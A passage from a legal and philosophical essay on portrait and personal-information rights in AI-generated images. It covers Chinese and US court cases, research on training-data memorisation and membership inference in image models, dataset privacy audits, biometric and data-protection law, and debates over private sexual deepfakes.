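The Beijing Internet Court's own summary of Liao's case, in its collection of model AI cases, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), confirms both findings. The judges compared the templates with the original videos and found the same makeup, hairstyle, clothing, movements, lighting and camera cuts, but a different face. They reasoned that a portrait must point to a specific person. The face is central to that, though distinctive body parts, voices or highly recognisable movements can also count. The judges held that makeup and clothing can be separated from the person wearing them, and that ordinary viewers of the templates would identify someone other than Liao.

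The personal-information claim succeeded because the judges treated making the template as processing Liao's personal information, which required her consent. The operator had collected footage containing her face, and the software fused features from a new photo with some of the facial features and expressions in the original. The judges ordered a written apology and compensation for emotional distress. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is in force.

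The court rejected Liao's claim based on recognition but accepted her claim based on derivation. The ruling therefore gives some legal support to Benn's view that an image can concern a person who is not identifiable in it. This support is limited because the judges relied on the processing of Liao's face. She might have had no claim over a template built from footage that never showed her face.

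Chinese courts treat people differently when their own face is the one inserted. A summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes a ruling that developers infringe portrait rights if they use someone's portrait for face-swapping without permission. The Beijing Internet Court also sided with an actress after two companies used her face for a character in a short drama and the public believed she had taken part (Cao, 2026, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*).

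A third party may have a claim in the same footage. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges in Liao's case, told Global Times that an operator who uses makeup, clothing, lighting and camera work without permission profits from other people's labour. The court left that issue to whoever held the relevant rights. *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer*, by the law firm CMS, describes a lawsuit over face-swapped versions of classical-style videos. The claimant sued as the holder of rights in the videos and did not need to have appeared in them.

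### Recognisable to whom

Whether an image identifies someone always depends on who is looking at it. Benn quotes a US federal statute on child sexual abuse images under which a child must be recognisable "by the person's face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this narrow and subjective. Few birthmarks are unique, or well enough known to identify anyone, and some features would identify us only to people close to us.

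An image can count as a particular person's likeness even if only a small group would recognise them, as a Beijing case shows. Cheng and Sun belonged to the same photography group on the messaging service WeChat. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photo into a sexualised cartoon and posted it to the group. According to the court's reasoning, translated in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright*, the cartoon matched the photo in the shape of the face, the pose and the styling, and group members could tell from these and from the surrounding conversation that it was Cheng. The judges found that Sun had infringed Cheng's portrait and reputation rights, although a stranger who saw the cartoon elsewhere would not have recognised Cheng.

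Context can identify a person even when the pictures alone would not. The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* includes a claim by a well-known hurdler, Liu, against an account that had used nine close-up pictures of him in an article promoting a domestic-help platform. Only one showed his face, and the others showed an eye, an ear, a hand, his feet and other parts of his body. The judges accepted that such pictures would not normally identify anyone on their own, but the article also mentioned an Olympic gold medal in Athens in 2004 and a world record of 12.88 seconds. The court found that this text made the pictures identifiable and awarded Liu 5,000 yuan. Removing a name from a generated image may therefore not protect the person if the caption or the place where it is posted identifies them.

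Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Chinese judges have too much discretion when they weigh all the circumstances, and that who must recognise the person should depend on the interest at stake. For dignity, it would be enough that the person can recognise themselves. For the interest in one's identity, people who know the person would have to be confident that the image can only be of them. For commercial value, the general public would have to recognise the person at a glance, without comparing the image with the original.

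Cheng's case illustrates the first two of these standards. Acquaintances recognised Cheng from the cartoon in the group. Sun also sent Cheng further distorted pictures in private messages that only she saw, and the judges found that these violated her personal dignity. Cheng probably could not have met the commercial standard.

But self-recognition is a very low threshold. The woman whose face matches the generated one at the bus stop would also recognise herself, as do readers convinced that a novelist has put them in a book. The threshold works for Cheng because Sun started from her photo and meant to depict her. If self-recognition were enough by itself, anyone who noticed a resemblance would have grounds for complaint.

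### Evoking a person without copying them

The American case that relies most heavily on recognition involved a robot. Vanna White presented the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, which had about forty million viewers a day. Samsung ran a magazine advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery, standing beside the show's game board in a pose White was famous for. The caption set the scene in 2012, about twenty years in the future, and called it the "longest-running game show". White neither agreed to the advertisement nor was paid for it, unlike other celebrities in the series.

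White sued under a California statute that covers name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, and under the state's judge-made right of publicity. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Goodwin (1992), writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that a robot with mechanical features was not White's likeness, which ended the statutory claim. The majority still let the judge-made claim go to a jury. It reasoned that the right protected a person's identity however an advertiser appropriated it, because clever advertisers would find a way around any fixed list of forbidden methods.

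Goodwin relied on earlier cases in which people could be identified without their faces being shown. A racing driver had been allowed to take a tobacco company to trial over a commercial that showed his car but not his features. The presenter Johnny Carson had a claim against a maker of portable toilets that used his show's introduction, "Here's Johnny", as a brand name. Goodwin wrote that many women wore gowns and blonde wigs, and some might turn letters on a board, but only White did all this on the Wheel of Fortune set. The defendants themselves called their advertisement the "Vanna White" ad.

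In March 1993 the court declined to rehear the case, and three judges dissented. Kozinski (1993), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, objected that the majority had given every famous person a right against anything that reminds viewers of them. Kozinski argued that nobody would think of White without the game board, and that with it a brunette, a man in women's clothes or a monkey in a wig would evoke her equally well. In Kozinski's view, the ruling therefore gave White control over her job, which an employer might one day want to give to someone else. Kozinski added that an advertiser could infringe the right by accident. A commercial made in Florida might remind viewers in Reno of a local news presenter, and the advertiser could be liable to someone it had never heard of.

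Requiring intention would rule out the news presenter example, but it would not have helped Samsung, whose agency chose the wig and gown to resemble White's. Nor would it answer the game-board objection. Goodwin's best reply is that the features together identify White, but the combination of costume, task and set would also describe whoever succeeded her on the show.

The Beijing judges defined a person's image more narrowly, treating clothing, hairstyle and staging as separable from the person. They probably would not have considered a robot made up of little else to be a portrait of White. Under Goodwin's approach, Liao might have reached a jury without her face being shown, as the racing driver did, if enough viewers recognised her from the costume and movements. She would still have needed a commercially valuable identity, which is what the American right protects. White's most obvious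 loss was the fee that the other celebrities in the series received, and most people whose faces end up in a generated image have no such fee to lose.

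## Being in the training data

The person in case A, whose holiday photo went from a blog into a training set, has no generated image to complain about, whereas Vanna White could point to an advertisement. Any complaint has to rest on the collection and the training, and its strength depends partly on how much of the photo the trained model retains.

### What a model keeps of one photo

Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes how they are trained. The software mixes a photo *x* with random noise *ε* and gives the model the result, *x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*, which is the clean photo when *a* is 1 and pure noise when *a* is 0. The model estimates the noise, and the software measures the error as the squared difference between the estimate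 and the real noise. It then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error and moves on to other photos. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the model remove it step by step.

The holiday photo leaves behind only these slight changes, mixed with the changes from every other photo. Stable Diffusion, for example, has 890 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 160 million images, which works out to about 5.6 parameters per image. At four bytes per parameter, that is an average of 22 bytes per image, roughly enough to store the words "a family on the beach". An uncompressed photo at the model's working size of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, about 35,000 times as much, so the model cannot be holding a copy of every picture.

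But training images do not all influence the model's parameters equally. A photo that appears a hundred times pushes them in the same direction a hundred times, and the model may learn to reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues tested for this by taking the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generating 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Each picture started from different noise, so the results should have differed. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised an image and compared the results with the training data.

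"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023) found 109 near copies of training images in Stable Diffusion's output, about one for every 3,200 captions tested. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of them. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, returned almost exactly the photo on her Wikipedia page. Most of the copied images appeared at least a hundred times in the training data, though a hundred copies is less than one in a million of the images used.

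This model is therefore fairly unlikely to copy someone's photo if it appears only once on a small blog. The researchers also tried to extract the 10,000 images least like the rest and got none. But they extracted three of the 500 most unusual images from Google's Imagen, although each had appeared only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attributed this to Imagen being a larger model, trained for longer on less data.

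Their definition of memorisation also does not cover a model learning what a famous person looks like. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable image of him that was not close to any single training picture. A model can therefore retain a person's likeness without retaining any photo of them, so removing duplicate photos from the training data does not protect celebrities.

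### Memorisation since 2023

Developers have since removed many duplicates from their data, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copying is much rarer in newer models trained on the cleaned data. Partial copying is harder to eliminate. Online shops often paste each new design onto the same photo of a person in a T-shirt, so thousands of pictures can differ only in the print on the shirt, and software that looks for duplicates can miss them.

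Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, used 108 short product phrases to generate 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without access to its training data. Of these phrases, 43 produced at least one stock picture, for a total of 67 pictures. Many were of rugs or shower curtains, but "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face. The researchers could name one of the people whose pictures appeared. A user who typed such a phrase would have no reason to think the face was real. Some outputs combined features from different photos, such as a tattoo from one and hair from another.

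The same phrases produced fainter resemblances in three later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1. How much today's commercial models memorise is largely unknown outside the companies that make them. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, was the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts. Extracting memorised images remains hard even with newer methods. *MGE* (2026) reports a low success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and attributes this to the variety of that model's outputs. A low rate can mean that a model has memorised little, or just that nobody has found the right prompt.

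### Finding out whether someone is included

The person in case A is unlikely to learn that the photo was used. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) points out that developers gather training data on a huge scale without careful records, and that it is hard to tell much from a finished model about its training data. Researchers have tried to infer from the model whether a developer used a particular image, or any image of a particular person.

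*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and image generators use it to interpret requests. The researchers gave versions of CLIP up to 30 photos of an actor and had each version match the photos to one of 1,000 names, using 21 caption phrasings. If a version matched most of the photos to the right name under even one phrasing, they concluded that its training data included captioned pictures of that actor.

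For models trained on LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, the test identified over 69 per cent of the actors who were in the data and wrongly flagged none who weren't. But only eight actors were in the second group, because the researchers struggled to find actors missing from the dataset. A controlled experiment on a smaller dataset gives better evidence. The researchers added 75 pictures each of 100 actors and left out another 100, and the test identified over 95 per cent of the first group and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the second. With one version of the model, it still identified about a quarter of the actors when the data included only one picture of each. The test works only if the model has linked a face to a name, so it could not help the person in case A if the blog caption didn't name them, as in "Day three, finally some sun".

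Testing for a single image is harder. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, reworded an image's caption many times and checked whether the model kept producing something close to the image, as it tends to do with images from its training data. When they allowed the method to wrongly flag 5 per cent of images outside the training data, it caught between 14 and 18 per cent of the training images. If someone tested 1,000 photos, half of them from the training data, the method at its best would correctly flag about 92 and wrongly flag 25, so more than one in five flagged photos would not have been in the data.

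The method worked much better on groups of 30 images that were either all in the training data or all absent from it. It ranked a used group above an unused one more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A photographer with a large portfolio might therefore gather useful evidence against a developer, but a person with one holiday photo could not.

Replacing real faces with synthetic ones does not entirely remove traces of the real faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) examined face-recognition models trained on synthetic faces and identified the dataset of real faces behind them in 54.5 per cent of cases. This reveals which dataset a developer used, but only indirectly whose faces were in it.

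### What auditors found

The datasets reveal far more personal information than the models do. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the CommonPool dataset, or 12.8 million samples, and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They also matched 168 résumés to real people's online profiles, and estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 such résumés. Some gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

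Ordinary photos can reveal private information too, because cameras often attach hidden data to the file. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and over a quarter of the tags the researchers checked gave exact coordinates. Around 6 per cent of the images with exact coordinates also carried someone's full name. The coordinates can show where a family stayed on holiday or, if the photo was taken at home, their address.

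CommonPool's curators acknowledged that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data, and anyone downloading it can turn off the default blurring of faces. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets over two million times. Case A assumes that the photo has no sensitive data attached, which leaves out much of what the audit found.

### The case that inclusion harms nobody

If the crawler had missed the blog, the model would be the same for every practical purpose, and so would the life of the person in the photo. On the counterfactual account, the crawler therefore did them no harm. Nobody has studied their face, and the software only adjusted some numbers. Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the photos they could extract, writing in 2023 that "no one appears to be immediately harmed", partly because the pictures were already public.

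People who object to inclusion can reply that they have lost control of the photo. Hong and colleagues describe a high school student who gave a news outlet an interview and a photo from an event for queer students. The photo later appeared in CommonPool with the student's name. The student had agreed to appear in an article, but probably not in a training dataset. Withdrawing is also difficult. When the researchers tried to download their sample, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, about a fifth of them because the website denied access. The captions were still in the dataset, and anyone who had downloaded the pictures earlier could keep them. When someone asked LAION to remove their leaked medical records, a member of its team answered that LAION did not host the images.

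A person whose photo is used in training loses the option of taking it down for good. Whether this harms them depends on whether they have any stake in using that option, and many people would never have wanted to. The argument works better as a claim that the person was wronged, though it still has to explain why someone who publishes a photo keeps any authority over copying when they accept that search engines will index it. One answer is that they published it to be seen, and training is a different use. European data protection law takes this view.

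Another reply is that inclusion exposes people to having their data extracted from the model later. Developers cannot recall copies of a published model, so future extraction methods will work on today's models. In small experiments, Nasr and colleagues also found that the better a model's pictures were, the easier it was to tell which images it was trained on. But the risk from the model seems small for one ordinary photo. The dataset is the greater danger, because anyone can read the names and addresses in it directly.

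Some people object that companies profit from their pictures without paying them. If a developer earned $500 million from a model trained on five billion images, an equal split would pay ten cents for the holiday photo. Even that is more than the photo contributes, because the model would earn just as much without it. The person also hasn't lost ten cents, since no one would otherwise have paid them for the photo. The professional models in T-shirts have a much stronger complaint. As Yarkoni and colleagues note, these models earn their living by posing for such images, and a shop that can generate the images may not hire anyone.

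The last reply is that training makes people easy to imitate, but how easy depends heavily on the number of pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a model could link name and face for about three in five actors with 25 to 50 pictures in LAION-400M. This does not prove that a generator could draw them, but it suggests that anyone might be able to imitate people well short of worldwide fame, such as local politicians or minor actors, by typing their names. This reply hardly applies to the person in case A, because one photo would not teach a model their face.

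### One person's loss and a shared grievance

Each of these replies is weak when applied to one photo, but the whole collection made the model possible. If the developer had left out every picture of a person, the model could not draw a convincing face. One could therefore argue that millions of people have been harmed collectively, even though none has been harmed individually.

Tiny losses to many people can add up to a large one. A thief who takes one cent from each of 100 million bank accounts costs the victims a million dollars in total, even if none of them notices. Copying photos is different because every owner still has the photo afterwards, and if each owner loses nothing, the total loss is also zero.

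An image model can reduce the work available to photographers and make fakes of people easier to produce, but these harms do not depend on whether a person's pictures were in the training data. Someone who has never appeared online can lose work to the model or become the subject of a fake made from a reference photo. Their complaint is about the model's existence, and they would have it even if the developer had paid for every picture.

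The people in the data share a grievance that outsiders lack, because the developer needed something from them as a group and took it without asking any of them. Individual compensation is a poor remedy, since the grievance is about the terms on which the developer took the pictures. A licensing rule, a levy, or a way to refuse before collection would fit it better. The developer can reply that asking billions of people is impossible, but that reply is weaker for purposes that don't require faces. CommonPool's curators found that models for matching pictures with captions performed about as well when they blurred the faces in the training images. Models that generate portraits presumably need faces.

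### Biometric law in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than most places in letting people sue without showing a loss. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to give written notice and get a signed release before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. She did not allege that anyone had misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. The statute sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

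The statute does not easily cover case A, because it excludes photographs and covers only what a company extracts from them. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because the company's software had analysed his face in pictures his friends had uploaded. The software turned each face into a string of numbers and compared it with those of users. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the statute protects only data that can identify a person, and the numbers could not identify a non-user.

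The slight changes that one photo makes to a model's parameters are even less useful for identifying someone than those strings of numbers, so under the reasoning in *Zellmer*, the person in case A would very probably lose. An actor whose name a model has linked to their face would have a better argument, although the model could have learned that link without a scan of face geometry.

The case against face recognition is clearer, because its purpose is to identify people. Clearview AI collected billions of pictures from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them by face. Takhshid (2024) reports in *Data as Likeness* that the company settled a case under the Illinois statute by agreeing to let residents block their faces from its search results, which requires sending the company a photo.

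### Data protection in Europe and the United States

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not it is public. The law therefore covers the holiday photo even though it appeared on the person's own blog. A company needs a legal basis for using the photo, and it must have a stated purpose for collecting data and collect only as much as that purpose requires. Hong and colleagues doubt that gathering billions of images in case they prove useful meets these requirements.

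American state laws are narrower. California and Oregon both exempt much of what people have made public themselves, so the same photo might not be protected. The exemptions do not cover leaked databases, and Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper cannot tell who made a picture public. If a cousin posted the holiday photo without asking, it is not obvious that the person in it has made anything public.

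The GDPR also governs the finished model unless the model is anonymous. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, refused to assume that models trained on personal data are anonymous. A developer has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through ordinary requests, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the training was unlawful.

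The research on extraction bears directly on this test. Only 109 copies were extracted in 175 million attempts, but the risk varies greatly between people, and a single short prompt was enough to extract Lotz's image. A model could therefore be close to anonymous for the person on the blog and not at all anonymous for her. A regulator could not detect that difference from the average storage per image.

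In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and gave weight to users' chance to object beforehand. The person in case A has no account with the developer and probably received no notice, so the chance to object would not have protected them.

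Hintersdorf and colleagues note that authorities have fined Clearview and made other companies delete data or models built from users' pictures without consent.

### Personal data as likeness

Takhshid proposes that American claimants instead rely on the tort of appropriation, the civil wrong of using another person's name or likeness for one's own advantage, which most states recognise. Takhshid argues that companies now exploit people's data more than any other part of their identity, so courts should treat identifiable personal data as likeness. Takhshid cites the *White* decision in support, because it protected more than a name or picture. The proposal would also help claimants get into federal court, since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* requires a harm with a close counterpart in older law.

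Takhshid limits the proposal to data that someone could, with moderate probability, link to a specific living person. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), an advertiser used a photo of a mother and daughter bathing in a stream. Neither face was visible, but the woman's husband recognised them at once, and New York's highest court let the claim proceed. The fact that a picture was already public does not rule out a claim either. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal posted a stranger's selfie from a public Instagram page beside a picture of himself apparently mocking the man's expression. A federal court let the man's appropriation claim proceed.

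Critics answer that companies value data only in bulk, so they are not appropriating any particular person's likeness. Takhshid replies that people remain identifiable when data is collected in bulk, and that the collection could not exist without each person's contribution. Hong and colleagues' audit supports the first point for datasets. The second point doesn't hold for each person individually, because the developer needs most of the pictures but could have done without any single one.

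Schultz (2023), in *The Right of Publicity*, makes a related proposal for face recognition software, which converts a person's features into data that represents that person alone. This is much closer to the old idea of taking someone's likeness than training an image generator is, because the trained generator keeps nothing recognisable of most people.

In case A, then, Takhshid's argument gives the person a possible claim against whoever collected the photo, because the photo identifies them, but little or no claim over the model. Even the claim over the photo is hard to limit, because a search engine also copies the blog for profit without asking and shows the picture to anyone who searches for it. Takhshid would let judges decide such cases one at a time, based on the circumstances.

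## Private images that nobody else sees

Case A involves a photo of a real person but no recognisable output. In Case B, the output is a recognisable sexual image of an acquaintance, but only the maker can ever see it and the acquaintance can never find out about it. Many people still feel that the maker has done something to the acquaintance, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

### The pervert's dilemma

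Carl Öhman, who devised the case, thinks this feeling is hard to defend without condemning something most people do. He sets out three claims.

1. It is wrong to make a sexual fake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally not wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. If the person can never find out about the fake and the maker can never share it, no morally important difference separates it from the fantasy.

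It sounds plausible that making a private sexual deepfake is wrong, that having an ordinary sexual fantasy is not, and that no morally relevant difference separates them, but these claims cannot all be true. We have to accept private fakes, condemn ordinary fantasies or find a difference. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on his argument, objects to the name because the puzzle is about people with ordinary fantasies, and calling them perverts condemns them in advance.

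The obvious differences between a private fake and a fantasy do not explain why the fake would be worse, though most people would like to find one that does. Öhman told Malbas that a fake often takes no more labour than a fantasy. If effort did matter, a fantasy that someone elaborated for weeks would be worse than an image that took one click. Öhman also sees no moral weight in the mere fact that a fake exists as a file. Files matter mostly because people can copy, steal or publish them, and his conditions rule that out.

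Lack of consent doesn't distinguish a private fake from a fantasy either, since people rarely ask permission to fantasise. Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions*, an essay about sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift, makes this point and suggests that the difference lies in publicity and believability. People can share a fake but not a fantasy, and viewers are more likely to believe a fake than a painting. This explanation fits the Swift images, one post of which reached 47 million views before it came down, but in case B nobody else sees the image, so it can't mislead viewers.

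One can also reject one of the first two claims. Some fantasies can be criticised for their content, such as cruelty, but Öhman claims only that fantasising about someone is not wrong in itself. The Philosophical Disquisitions post casts more doubt on the claim that the fake is wrong. It suggests that the fake would probably seem less objectionable without its main harms, and that there is little practical use in debating a leak-proof technology that does not exist.

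The hypothetical case is closer to real life than this suggests, because some images do stay hidden. Someone who makes a fake of an acquaintance and permanently deletes it the next morning, before anybody else has seen it, nearly meets Öhman's conditions. The acquaintance was at risk for one night. If that risk is the whole complaint, it is about as serious as the complaint of someone whose intimate photos, taken with consent, were on a badly protected phone for a night. Most people who object to the fake think the risk is only part of what is wrong with it.

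### Öhman's way out

Öhman resolves the dilemma with the idea of a level of abstraction, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi took from computer science. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to consider. A high level leaves out most features, and a low level includes more. If we know only that Dave and Emma are human beings, we will say that Dave owes Emma what anyone owes anyone. If we also know that Dave is Emma's father, we will say that he owes her much more. Öhman argues that some wrongs are visible only at a low level. For example, a racial insult may not bother its target but still harm the group the target belongs to.

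If the maker and the acquaintance are considered only as two people, A and B, Öhman finds no reason to treat the fake as worse than a fantasy. Once gender is considered, the fake belongs to a practice in which men mostly make sexual images of women for other men. Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 per cent of these put women's faces on performers' bodies. Öhman thinks this practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single image can be shown to do so. Fantasising is different because it is a common part of human life and does not depend on such a practice, although some fantasies may reflect it.

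He therefore concludes that the practice of making sexual fakes is wrong, but that a single private fake, considered alone, is no worse than a fantasy. People condemn the single fake because they cannot think about it without also thinking of the practice. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also treats such images as instruments of gendered power, and argues that their main harm comes from being made and shared without consent, not from deceiving people.

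Öhman accepts that a fake of a famous actress is worse than one of a male politician. Kirkpatrick imagines that the person in the image is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, and expects most people to say that the maker wrongs him too. If the maker does wrong him, gender inequality may make many fakes worse, but it cannot fully explain why they are wrong. Öhman could reply that people who object on the man's behalf are carrying over their reaction to the usual case, a fake of a woman.

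That reply does not solve another problem, which arises even when the acquaintance is a woman. If the image is wrong because it contributes to the degradation of women, then every woman has the same complaint against the maker, and the acquaintance has no special grievance about a picture of her own face. Benn, who is sympathetic to feminist arguments of this kind, similarly criticizes them for describing harm to people who are not in the picture.

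The argument is also weakest for private images, the case it was meant to solve. The Philosophical Disquisitions post points out that whether fakes sustain the oppression of women depends on how people share them and use them as weapons, and nobody does either with an image that only its maker can see. The post adds that the argument could also condemn a man's private sketches of women he has met, since he might draw them out of the same attitudes. Öhman thinks such sketches do not currently help sustain that oppression, though they could in a different society.

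Öhman told Malbas that other coherent solutions might exist and that he would be curious to see them. Most of the solutions other philosophers have proposed begin with the person in the picture.

### Domination and self-representation

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, keep the feminist argument but apply it to individuals. On the forum where sexual fakes first spread, people casually requested images of particular actresses, and some requested former girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen infer that these users wanted power over a specific woman, in the form of an external version of her that would do whatever they demanded. They call this virtual domination and class it as a harm, because representing a person in sexual encounters to which she never agreed invades her autonomy.

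This gives the acquaintance a complaint that other women lack. But Rini and Cohen do not discuss images that nobody else sees, and their account fits such images badly. Their evidence comes from people who traded fakes with one another, and they rely on the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin's definition of objectification, which concerns people turned into things "through social means" and then bought and sold. The maker in case B trades nothing, and the acquaintance can still make all the same decisions about their own sexual life. That leaves the maker's attitude, which someone who only fantasises may share.

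The maker need not have any attitude towards the acquaintance in particular. Kirkpatrick imagines software that picks its subjects at random from public photographs, so that the maker never learns who is in the image. Making the image may still sexualise that person, but it changes nothing in their life, so it is hard to call it a harm. The Prindle Institute essay would count disrespect as a harm even when it has no further consequences. Under the definitions used here, disrespect that leaves the acquaintance no worse off is a wrong, not a harm.

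De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, focuses less on the maker's attitude than on what a face means to its owner. De Ruiter thinks a fake is wrong mainly when it realistically portrays people in ways they would object to, though deceiving viewers or acting with malicious intent can also make it wrong. The same technology can be used acceptably, for example to give an artificial voice to someone who has lost theirs through illness.

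De Ruiter's argument draws partly on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means, and partly on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies rather than simply having them. Others recognise us and come to know us through our faces and voices, so a realistic moving copy of one's own face is very hard to disown. De Ruiter quotes a woman who wanted to shout "That's not me!" at such a video. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which protects them from hyper-realistic footage to which they would object but does not let them control every portrayal. Films, video games, cartoons and books rarely violate this right, because they use actors who perform their own parts or invented characters.

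De Ruiter says that a sexual fake would wrong the person portrayed even if nobody else saw it. But the person portrayed might still see it, and in case B the acquaintance cannot. The Kantian part of de Ruiter's argument seems to cover case B, because the maker uses the acquaintance's face for a purpose that the acquaintance would reject. The part about identity covers it less well, because it concerns how other people's perceptions shape a person's identity, and in case B nobody else sees the image. Kirkpatrick concludes that de Ruiter's account explains only what is wrong with distribution. That overlooks the Kantian argument, but this argument also has trouble with the dilemma, because someone who fantasises about an unwilling person may also be using them as a means.

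The philosophers Story and Jenkins accept that their account may not apply to private images. They hold that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in managing their own relationships. Distributing a deliberately false portrayal of someone without their consent violates this right, so it is always wrong to some degree, though stronger reasons could outweigh that wrong. Private creation worries them, but Kirkpatrick quotes their conclusion that it is "not obvious" that the maker "does anything inherently wrong".

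Their reason is that tampering has to be intentional. Someone who looks at a private fake of an acquaintance may start to see and treat that person differently without trying to change their identity. The same can happen to someone who fantasises about an acquaintance.

This points to one way the acquaintance in case B could be harmed. Under Öhman's conditions, nobody else sees the image, but the maker can still meet the acquaintance at work. If the image makes the maker contemptuous or overfamiliar, the acquaintance is worse off without knowing why. This harm would come from the maker's conduct, so a maker who behaved exactly as before would not cause it.

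### Permission to make the image

Benn's argument that the maker needs permission to create the image begins with photographs. Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether it is permissible to photograph it. A witness may give evidence in a British court, but photographing them there is illegal. War crimes are wrong, but photographing them often is not. If a couple have sex in a rented flat where the owner has hidden a camera, they have done nothing wrong, but they have agreed only to sex and not to being recorded. Benn concludes that making a sexual image requires its own consent.

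Benn extends this to fakes by relying on the view that an image made from someone's photos is still an image of them. The original photos may have been innocent, but a change of context can turn an innocent picture into pornography. The philosopher Michael Rea observed that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in the magazine *Hustler* but was not when it appeared in *Life*. He defines material as pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. In case B, the maker is the entire intended audience, so the image is pornography by this definition.

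Benn also explains why the more familiar complaints of defamation and invasion of privacy would not be enough. Defamation requires damage to a person's reputation, but people could object to a fake even if it showed nothing their society considers shameful. Invasion of privacy requires an intrusion, but a maker who starts from a public photo and invents the rest learns nothing about the person's private life. Posting photos online is not permission either. Hardly anyone who accepts a website's terms knows what they are accepting, and Benn doubts that people can give blanket consent to sexual images.

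The need for consent is clearer for the hidden camera than for a fake. The camera gives the owner access to the couple's real private life, and Benn agrees that a fake does not. A critic could say that the camera requires consent because of this access, so a fake does not require it. Benn replies that privacy concerns themselves come down to consent, because people often let others into their private lives and only uninvited access violates their privacy.

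That reply does not show that a fake needs consent. People need someone's consent only for things that person has authority over. Benn argues that the acquaintance has authority over the fake because it depicts the acquaintance and is sexual. Without both features, the argument would cover far too much, since people make pictures of one another all the time without asking. The requirement that the image be sexual has also been challenged.

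### Why sex should make a difference

In 2024, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in damages after two men allegedly made sexual deepfakes of her and put them online. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, asks what people would have thought if the men had instead made a video of her eating an apple or playing the piano. Most people would think the sexual video much worse, even though she would have consented to neither. Lack of consent therefore cannot explain the difference, and the explanation must have something to do with sex.

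Räsänen argues that this creates a problem for anyone who also accepts online sex work, such as selling sexual videos on OnlyFans. If sex is special because it is an intimate expression of love, then selling videos of it to strangers seems objectionable too. If sex is an ordinary activity like eating, then a sexual fake should be no worse than a fake of someone eating an apple. The argument adapts one by the philosopher David Benatar about casual sex and rape. Räsänen defends neither sexual fakes nor a ban on sex work, and concludes that everyone must accept something uncomfortable.

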